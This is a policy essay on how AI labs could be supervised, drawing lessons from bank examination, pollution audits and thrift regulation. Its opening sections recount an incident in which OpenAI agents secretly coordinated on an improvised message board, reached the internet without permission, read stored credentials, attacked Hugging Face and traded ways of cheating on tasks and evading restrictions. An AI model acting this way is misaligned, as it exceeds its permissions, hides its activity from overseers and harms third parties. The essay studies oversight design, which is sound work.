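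### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The OpenAI incident is a good test of what each kind of outsider might have noticed, because the company has published a timeline. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the message board. Axios reports that staff on call investigated and decided the evaluation could continue.

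The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security team opened an incident on July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. It cleaned up and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated properly only after another alert on July 19. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and told the public the next day.

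The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board that a different team had seen in May. This weakens the simplest case for supervision, that an official can make a lab disclose a danger it knows about. OpenAI had the facts for about eight weeks, but nobody had connected them. Reporting laws don't help much either. California's 15-day deadline starts when a lab discovers an incident, and a lab that misreads the warning signs may not think it has discovered one.

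A resident examiner would have had three chances to notice a problem: the sighting in May, the June alert and the July 5 incident. The July 5 incident was probably the best chance, because an examiner who had talked to both teams could have asked whether the two problems were related and whether the tests should stay off until someone found out. OpenAI would have had three days to act before the new message board appeared.

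An examiner might have made the same decision as the staff on call on June 27, who knew OpenAI's systems far better than an official would and saw no reason to stop. The examiner would have faced the same alert among many others, most of them presumably harmless. A formal examination would also have been far too slow. If examiners had sent an entry letter on May 29 with the Federal Reserve's 37 days' notice, their examination would have opened on July 5.

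A periodic auditor would probably have missed all three events, but might have found the underlying gap in monitoring months earlier. OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in which the agents escaped. When OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on records from the incident, it concluded the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A periodic auditor who listed every place where models could run code, and asked which monitors covered each one, would have found the gap, but only if the audit covered internal evaluations.

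Someone who relied on public reports would have known nothing until July 16, when Hugging Face announced a breach, and would not have known of OpenAI's role until July 21. Yet some related activity was publicly visible. Starting in May, a swarm of agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers, using it to swap ways of cheating on tasks and getting around restrictions. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the web, The Next Web reports. Without inside access, they linked the agents to OpenAI through account names and server logs, which were suggestive but not conclusive. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had known for weeks, then acknowledged that the agents were its own.

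OpenAI did understand the wiki incident and chose not to announce it. A legal duty to answer an examiner's questions would have helped more in that case than in May.

### What an invitation bought

A contract can work much faster than a statute when a lab is willing. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, arrived on July 29, eight days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack. The EU's requests for information became public in mid-October.

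METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms on which three researchers worked at OpenAI. Over six days on site, they got more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. As at Anthropic, METR took no payment but used the company's models for free, in this case about $400,000 worth. When METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more.

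But OpenAI chose to limit the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the sighting in May. The terms also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned repairs. So the outsiders learned a great deal about why the agents behaved as they did, but had no mandate to ask why the people who saw the first signs hadn't stopped them. An examiner would have started with that question, since it concerns management rather than the model.

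OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. It also disclosed that, while writing, its staff were aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it softened them.

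### Staff who talk to outsiders

Outsiders can rarely understand a lab's files on their own, so they depend on employees to tell them what a log means and which document is missing. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

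The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Jasmine Wang, the third, said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

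According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI hasn't given details. It told *Fortune*, Forlini's magazine, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR.

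Outsiders can't settle this from the public record. A company has to be able to discipline employees who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. In a joint letter, the three researchers warned that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak up and might give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed new agreements with METR in November. But the firings could still be making employees afraid to speak up, even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little.

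A law could draw that line more clearly. Federal law forbids banks from punishing employees who give their regulator information about possible violations of law, gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety. SB 53 protects some safety staff at AI labs, but only when they take serious concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, which leaves out METR. An engineer who reports a danger to the attorney general therefore has better protection than one who tells an evaluator her employer brought in to look for dangers. Legislators could fix this without creating a supervisor, by protecting staff who give honest answers to any evaluator the lab has formally admitted.

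### The security cost

Every outsider with deep access is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Government supervisors carry this risk as well as private evaluators. In April 2025, the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its staff's email and reached sensitive information about the condition of the banks it examines. Some large banks reportedly responded by sending it less information electronically. An AI supervisor's files would be an even more attractive target.

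Hurel and her colleagues give the most detailed account of the risks from private evaluators. They worked with 39 experts, including some from frontier labs, and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get. They compare six types of access, from asking a model questions to reaching the computers it runs on, against seven security risks. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords, and access that someone forgets to remove after the evaluation ends. Their account doesn't cover government regulators, but most of the same risks would apply to them too.

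They recommend controls based on familiar security principles: giving evaluators only the access their task requires, only for as long as it requires, and dividing responsibilities between evaluators and the lab. These rules work well for a defined test but less well for an examination, because examiners often find the important problem while looking for something else. A strict need-to-know rule could easily have kept the May sighting from anyone investigating the July 5 outage.

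Working on the lab's premises avoids some of this conflict. Examiners could read widely in a secure room, on machines that record every document they open and can't copy files to the outside. They would leave with only their conclusions. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that outsiders can do useful investigations largely this way. But the lab's own network isn't necessarily safe. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Examiners would need to keep their notes and unused test questions in separate storage that the lab's models can't reach.

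The harder problem is that the lab runs the secure room. If managers can see which files examiners open, they can guess what the examiners suspect and prepare their answers. The access records could instead go to an independent security officer whom managers can't overrule, and the lab could see them only if it suspected a leak. A private evaluator would have to negotiate for this arrangement, while a supervisor could require it before the lab trains its next model.

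## Whether examiners or auditors can be expert and independent

Even with full access to a lab's files, an examiner or auditor must understand them and be willing to report what they contain. Few people have the expertise, and most of those who do work for a lab, used to work for one, or could earn far more by joining one. Supervisors and auditors both recruit from this group, so both have trouble finding staff who are expert and independent.

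### How many people it takes

In 2014, the Federal Reserve's teams at the eight largest American banks had 15 to 20 people each. No organization that checks AI labs could put a team of that size in every lab. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) reports that METR has about 35 employees, so a single team of 20 would take more than half of them. The figures for the three government bodies in the table below are approximate and date from 2025, so they may have grown since.

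| Who | Staff | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve team at one of the largest banks | 15–20 | One bank |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | One lab |
| METR as a whole | About 35 | Several labs, plus its own research |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Models from the leading labs, plus research |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | General-purpose models, plus wider AI policy |
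| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably a few dozen | Voluntary testing and standards |

Gyges compares METR's 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands and concludes that METR couldn't even record what the company does, let alone check it. But by the same reasoning, bank supervision couldn't work either. JPMorgan Chase has roughly 300,000 employees, so a Federal Reserve team of 20 has one person for every 15,000 employees. If Anthropic has 5,000 employees, METR's team of six has one person for about every 830.

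That ratio makes METR look better staffed than it is, though. Most bank employees do routine work that examiners rarely need to look at, and the OCC sends its own examiners to the same banks. Examiners can also rely on standard financial reports and on the bank's internal auditors and risk managers, while evaluators at an AI lab have to produce much of their evidence themselves.

A few experts can find a lot if the question is narrow. METR's *Updates* lists a March 2026 report by a staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI. But a continuous supervisor would also have to read every alert, follow every training run and ask managers about their decisions, which is too much work for two people.

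Pay makes it hard to build bigger teams. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Labs often advertised research engineer jobs at $300,000 or more, plus shares that might be worth much more than the salary.

Congress lets American bank regulators set their own pay scales, and the OCC covers its costs with fees on banks. An AI supervisor could be given the same advantages. If it paid 200 examiners an average of $500,000 each, the bill would be $100 million a year, or $20 million each for five labs. That is about a third of one percent of the $6 billion a lab like Larkfield spends on research each year. The labs could easily afford it, but Congress might object to paying examiners more than the president earns.

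The UK institute hired its technical staff on much lower pay. Some researchers will take a pay cut to work on safety, especially if the job lets them study several labs' models. METR also recruits such researchers, and they tend to have friends on the labs' safety teams.

### Careers between banks and regulators

Regulatory capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, officials go easy on a firm because they hope to get something from it, usually a better-paid job. In cultural capture, they spend so much time with the firm's staff that they come to see its problems as the staff do, even if the firm offers them nothing.

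The evidence on regulators' careers is less damning than most people would expect. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for an American bank regulator to study when regulators leave for private jobs. If regulators get those jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave when enforcement is heavy. If banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, more should leave when enforcement is heavy, because banks then value that knowledge more.

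Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for industry in the places and periods where agencies issued severe orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, more often. This counts against the idea that regulators generally trade leniency for jobs. But they may still favor complicated rules because expertise in those rules will later earn them more.

The evidence is also quite indirect. Industry-wide totals could easily hide a few senior examiners who are lenient with a prospective employer, and Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out distortions on that scale. A bank under a severe order also has an obvious reason to hire someone who knows what examiners want, whether or not that person was strict as an examiner.

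The findings on retention are more useful for designing an AI agency. About 88 percent of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was strong. The data come from CVs posted online, and people who post them may change jobs more often than those who don't, so the true departure rates could be lower. An AI supervisor would be hiring during a boom, and it would probably lose its best people fastest when the labs were growing fastest and it needed those people most.

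### What went wrong at the New York Fed

Cultural capture is harder to measure, so most of the evidence comes from insiders' accounts. In 2009 the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the coming financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen employees, who described colleagues deferring to the banks, fearing to contradict their bosses, and weakening findings to reach consensus. One reported seeing capture set in within weeks of starting the job.

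Beim recommended hiring independent-minded experts who would speak up. The New York Fed later brought in specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* released parts of the recordings.

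In one recording, the examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that their senior official thought was legal but shady. They raise it with Goldman fairly gently, and afterward one of them worries that pushing harder might discourage Goldman from volunteering information in the future. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change that finding.

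The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. Her recordings cover one team, and she chose when to record. But they closely match Beim's interviews, even though she arrived after his report. Hiring people who speak up evidently doesn't help much if their managers still value a smooth relationship with the bank.

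In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the OCC had policies meant to prevent capture but also gaps, notably in how examiners documented decisions and how the agency tracked conflicts of interest. The review didn't establish that banks had captured anyone. Still, poor records make capture very hard to detect, because a later reader can't tell whether an examiner dropped a finding for a good reason.

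The worry in the Santander recording would be stronger at an AI lab. If Goldman had stopped volunteering information, the examiners could have demanded it. An evaluator with no legal right of access would have much more to lose by pushing the lab.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

An auditor has a more direct reason to please the firm, because the firm is the auditor's customer. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

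Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in the study, a certified private firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm.

The system already had safeguards that seemed sensible: the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

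The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system as a control group, and the rest moved to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
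- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants met the limit for particles from their boilers, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, but only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell there. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard in 29 percent of cases.

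These false reports fell by about 80 percent under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution under the new incentives, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It had used those penalties readily, ordering the power or water cut off at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the study.

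Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The old system already had auditor rotation and the threat of losing a license, yet about a third of the passing results its auditors reported were false. Those safeguards probably won't be enough for AI audits while the lab picks and pays the auditor.

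Two features of the Gujarat audits would be hard to reproduce for AI labs. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney a week later and get a comparable number, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model is safe. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close the plant. Honest audits of AI labs might have much less effect if nobody with similar powers read them.

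### Paying the evaluators of AI labs

One current arrangement looks much like the old Gujarat system. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards from inside the company, and agreed to pay for the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

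Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source existed yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without this contract, but the managers who run its Anthropic business would presumably hate to lose it, and their interests matter more here than the firm's total sales.

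Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, also generally charges the labs. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve a fair market price. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab off that lab's evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts, but they don't remove the hope of a second contract, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

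METR, by contrast, takes no fees. It is funded by donations, with a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR bans gifts from employees of frontier labs. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that under an earlier rule it was open to gifts from individual lab employees below the senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding.

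Gyges thinks METR still isn't independent. METR accepts free use of the labs' models, which the labs would otherwise sell for large sums. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges also traces funding links between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR grew out of a group that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving had also funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected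 the RAND money to reach METR but admits having no proof. This is the weakest part of the case. Even if the suspicion is right, the funders would be two steps removed from METR's findings.

The social ties are harder to dismiss, and others have reported more of them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Labs and safety officials also defend such ties more generally, Curi reports, pointing out that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

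That defense is true, and it applies equally to a government supervisor, which would have to hire many of the same people. It explains why the conflicts exist but doesn't make them harmless. The usual remedy is to disclose them in detail and keep the people with the most serious conflicts off the work.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, shows how far current rules fall short of that. Evaluators who use the AEF-1 standard report whether any of their staff "simultaneously work for" the lab or its direct competitors. They can answer no even if a staff member left the lab last month or hopes to join it next month. During METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but a reader who relied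 on the checklist would have missed them.

Scientific journals set a stricter standard. Bak-Coleman notes that the leading journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also doesn't bar an evaluator from having financial ties to a lab's competitor, although it requires disclosure of any shares the competitor owns in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now analyzes models for OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work. But OpenAI's rivals would gain from a harsh report about OpenAI, so it would be better if none of them owned part of its evaluators.

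The most serious conflict concerns access rather than money, because METR needs access to do its work and each lab decides how much to give. The labs have also had some say over METR's wording. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

METR has kept criticizing Anthropic's evidence anyway, but a good record under its current staff isn't a safeguard. On this point, Gyges is right that METR's position is nothing like a bank supervisor's.

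### Which remedies would help

Bank supervisors already rotate examiners, and Wills suggests moving them at least every five years. Five years is probably far too long at an AI lab, where the staff, models and methods may all have changed in two. But a new examiner needs months to learn how a lab works, so it would make sense to stagger the moves and replace perhaps a third of the team each year. An examiner reassigned from one lab to a competitor also knows the first lab's secrets, so rotation needs strict confidentiality rules.

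Cooling-off periods target material capture. Federal law already bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave the agency, from joining a bank they recently examined. Wills suggests several years for AI. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted a lifetime ban on officials working at firms they had regulated. But Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on moving between regulators and banks could make it harder to attract and keep able people, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

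The warning matters more for AI than for banking. A former examiner of all the leading labs might have nowhere to do frontier research during a ban, whereas a former examiner of one bank can choose among thousands of others. A long ban would therefore put off many of the best candidates. The agency could instead pay departing examiners to wait before joining a lab. If it had 200 examiners and they left at the same rate as the bank regulators who joined in 2008, about 28 would leave each year. Paying each of them $500,000 for a year away from the labs would cost about $14 million. Even if they left twice as fast, this would be a modest addition to a $100 million payroll.

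Cross-firm examinations are the best available answer to cultural capture. A specialist team might spend three weeks at each lab checking how it controls its internal models. The team would have less time to form friendships with each lab's staff, and could quickly see if a practice one lab called "industry standard" was unusually lax. It would also know each lab less well, so it should work alongside the teams dedicated to individual labs. METR already gets some of this benefit from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

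A levy on the labs would pay for public examiners or private auditors without letting any lab control the fee. The levy should be compulsory and follow a fixed formula, such as a share of research spending. If labs could choose which overseer to pay, overseers would have a reason to compete by being lenient.

Random assignment would help private auditors most, since a lab couldn't choose a friendly auditor or drop a harsh one. But far fewer groups can evaluate a frontier lab than the 42 audit firms the Gujarat experiment drew on in its first year. Of the four groups that OpenAI has let in, Goodfire would have to be excluded from auditing Anthropic, which has invested in it, and perhaps from auditing Anthropic's competitors too. Three groups would then share all the work, and each lab would get the same auditors again every few years. Random assignment will work properly only once there are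 more qualified auditors, which a guaranteed income from a levy might encourage.

Someone also has to check the auditors. A second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests, as in Gujarat, and compare the results. Where no measurement is reliable enough for that, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. At Larkfield, the agency could arrange with one or two senior engineers to put a fake incident in the logs, such as a model copying its own files to an outside server. An auditor who missed it or left it out of the report would not get the next assignment.

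## Whether closer supervision makes banks take less risk

Expert, independent examiners are worth their cost only if the firms they watch become safer. No government has examined an AI lab in this way, so nobody can test directly whether they do, but economists have studied the question in detail in banking. Most find that banks take less risk when regulators supervise them more closely. The better studies are convincing evidence about banks but much weaker evidence about AI labs.

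### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing banks that supervisors watch closely with banks they mostly leave alone is a misleading test of whether supervision reduces risk, because supervisors spend more time where they expect trouble. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) found that Federal Reserve supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on banks with the two worst ratings as on banks with the best.

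Supervision that reduces risk can look useless or even harmful if supervisors spend more time on weak banks. Suppose a weak bank has a 20 percent chance of serious trouble next year and a sound bank has a 2 percent chance. If supervisors double their hours at the weak bank and this halves its risk to 10 percent, it is still five times as likely as the sound bank to get into trouble.

Researchers can adjust for a bank's rating, but supervisors often know things that the rating doesn't reflect yet. An examiner who hears that a bank's most cautious lending officer has resigned may plan extra visits months before the accounts show any damage. Eisenbach and colleagues found that more supervisory hours seemed to make almost no difference to a bank's chance of severe distress when they adjusted only for ratings, size and similar factors. They found a large effect once they isolated changes in hours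 that were unrelated to the bank's condition.

Recessions cause a similar problem, since they can weaken banks and overstretch supervisors at the same time. Governments also tend to tighten rules and supervision together after a crisis, which makes it hard to tell which worked. The best studies therefore use a change in supervision that was unrelated to the banks' health and left the rules as they were.

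### A regulator that lost its supervisors

The clearest case is an office move by a supervisor of savings and loan associations, which Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. These associations, also called thrifts, take deposits and traditionally lend to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach.

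Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and most of the rest were clerks or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a normal load was three thrifts per supervisor. Separate federal examiners, who checked the thrifts' books but had little power to act, also made far fewer visits. Supervision didn't return to normal for about two years.

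The move was a good test because the reason for it had nothing to do with the health of the thrifts, and federally chartered thrifts in the five states still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere. Congress had also just allowed thrifts to expand into commercial property, land development and construction, where most of their managers had little experience. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk mainly by the share of a thrift's assets in these riskier investments.

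They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In the example below, the 1982 figures are the real averages. The later figures are invented but reproduce the study's simplest estimate of the effect, about 5 percentage points.

| Riskier investments as a share of assets | End of 1982 | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
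| Thrifts in the five states | 9.8% | 15.3% | +5.5 points |
| Thrifts elsewhere | 7.3% | 7.8% | +0.5 points |
| Difference | 2.5 points | 7.5 points | +5.0 points |

The estimated effect of losing supervisors is 5.0 points, which is the 5.5-point rise in the five states (from 9.8 to 15.3) minus the 0.5-point rise elsewhere (from 7.3 to 7.8). The 5.5-point rise alone would overstate the effect because thrifts elsewhere also took slightly more risk. The later 7.5-point gap between the two groups would overstate it too, since 2.5 points of that gap existed before anyone resigned.

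The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the supervisors had stayed. Nobody can prove that, but the two groups had moved in parallel during the year before the office closed. When Kandrac and Schlusche adjusted for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances, their estimate of the average effect fell to 3.3 points. The effect grew over time, to more than 7 points by the end of 1985.

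The most obvious alternative explanation is the falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended. But thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on much more risk than thrifts in neighboring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the five states, which faced the same local economy as the thrifts but had different supervisors, showed no comparable increase in risk.

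The thrifts stopped building up extra risk when supervision returned. In early 1986 the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive inspections. The borrowed staff knew almost nothing about the individual thrifts when they arrived, so an outside team can evidently make a difference without long familiarity with a firm, though that familiarity may still be useful.

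While they had little supervision, thrifts in the five states also grew 15 to 21 percent more than thrifts elsewhere. They looked safer because their reported capital seemed to improve, but they had padded it with items such as goodwill, which is worth little when a thrift fails. Without the padding, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere, a serious loss because the average thrift had very little real capital to begin with.

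Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars. They call this calculation naive, and it is the roughest estimate in the study. They applied the relationship between risky investments and failure at thrifts in other districts to thrifts in these five states. They have firmer evidence that failing thrifts stayed open too long. A year before they closed, failed thrifts in the five states were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have less capital than the rules required.

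The study has limits even as evidence about banking. It compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it can't show how much one more examiner would add at a well-staffed agency. These thrifts also had new freedoms and little capital to lose, which made risky bets unusually tempting. All of them were in one district, so something else that affected only that district's thrifts at about the same time could have contributed, although the checks make that unlikely.

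### What extra attention buys

A regulator with a full staff wants to know whether more supervision helps when banks already have some. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies this using the Federal Reserve System's twelve districts. Their boundaries have stayed the same since 1913, although the banks inside them have changed enormously. Each district has its own supervisors, who give extra attention to its largest banks.

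In 2014, a bank with $25 billion in assets would have been the second largest in the St. Louis district but outside the top five in the San Francisco district. It would therefore get more attention from supervisors in St. Louis, although it would be no larger or riskier there. Using records of supervisors' hours from 2006 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues found that the top banks in a district received more than twice as many hours as expected for their size, complexity, performance and ratings.

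They then matched each top bank with two similar banks that didn't rank near the top of their own districts, and compared the results from 1991 to 2014. The top banks had much steadier earnings and about 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans, depending on the method. The gap was widest during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage.

Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours reduce the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9 or 10 percent. This makes the bank safer by about as much as adding capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets, which is a large effect. They warn against treating supervisory hours and capital as interchangeable, since hours are only a rough measure of attention and don't capture the quality of supervision.

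The top banks may differ from their matches in ways the data don't show. For instance, one of the biggest banks in a region might attract better managers or more loyal customers. Hirtle and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out, including matching on recent profits and market value, and the main results held. But they couldn't track banks entering or leaving the top group, because this happened too rarely.

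The study also excludes the largest banks, because they have no match among the lower-ranked banks in other districts. The largest top bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. The results therefore come from mid-sized and fairly large banks, whereas proposals to put resident teams inside AI labs take the very largest banks as their model.

The study also doesn't explain how supervisors' attention reduces risk. The top banks didn't receive significantly more formal findings than the banks they were matched with. Hirtle and colleagues suggest two other explanations but can't test them. Supervisors' questions may help a bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want to lend more, or supervisors may pass on good practices from other banks.

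Eisenbach and colleagues used the same geographic quirk and two other reasons why hours vary. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. Examiners also visit small, simple, healthy banks only every other year, so hours at those banks are concentrated in exam years, and that schedule has little to do with current problems. The data cover about 770 bank holding companies from 1998 to 2014.

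All three sources of variation suggest that more supervisory hours reduce the risk of severe distress, which Eisenbach and colleagues define as failure or a rating of 4 or 5. In an average year, about 5.3 percent of sampled banks were in severe distress. Doubling the hours at a bank lowered its risk for the following year by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by about 8 points at the riskiest banks.

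Supervisors assign the ratings themselves, so they aren't a fully independent measure of a bank's health. The study also looks at bank failures, and its model implies that doubling hours would cut the annual risk of failure by about 1 percentage point. The average risk was only 0.5 percent, and a risk can't fall below zero, so the direction of that estimate is more believable than its size.

Most of this evidence also comes from researchers at the agencies that do the supervising. All three researchers who wrote the district study worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as did two of the three who wrote the study of hours. This is hard to avoid because the agencies keep supervisors' hours and banks' ratings confidential, so outside economists can't simply download the data and check the results.

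### When the examiner changes

How much attention a bank gets also depends on who supervises it and from where. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash to their owners, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same area at the same time, all of which raised their risk of failure.

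In their own summary of the research, Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflict of interest that might arise from examiners growing too friendly with banks they see every day. A second study of office closures, *The effects of regulatory office closures on bank behavior* by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, similarly found that the affected banks had larger loan losses and failed more often in the crisis of 2008 and 2009. It also found signs that nearby supervisors had made banks recognize losses sooner and had limited large payouts.

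These office closures are weaker evidence than the move to Dallas because a regulator chooses which offices to close. They still count against the idea that examiners could supervise an AI lab mainly by reading its records from a government building. Bank examiners could also read records from a distance, yet banks took more risk when their examiners were farther away. Some of the difference may come from losing staff who knew the bank, and some from losing the casual conversations through which examiners learn which records to ask for.

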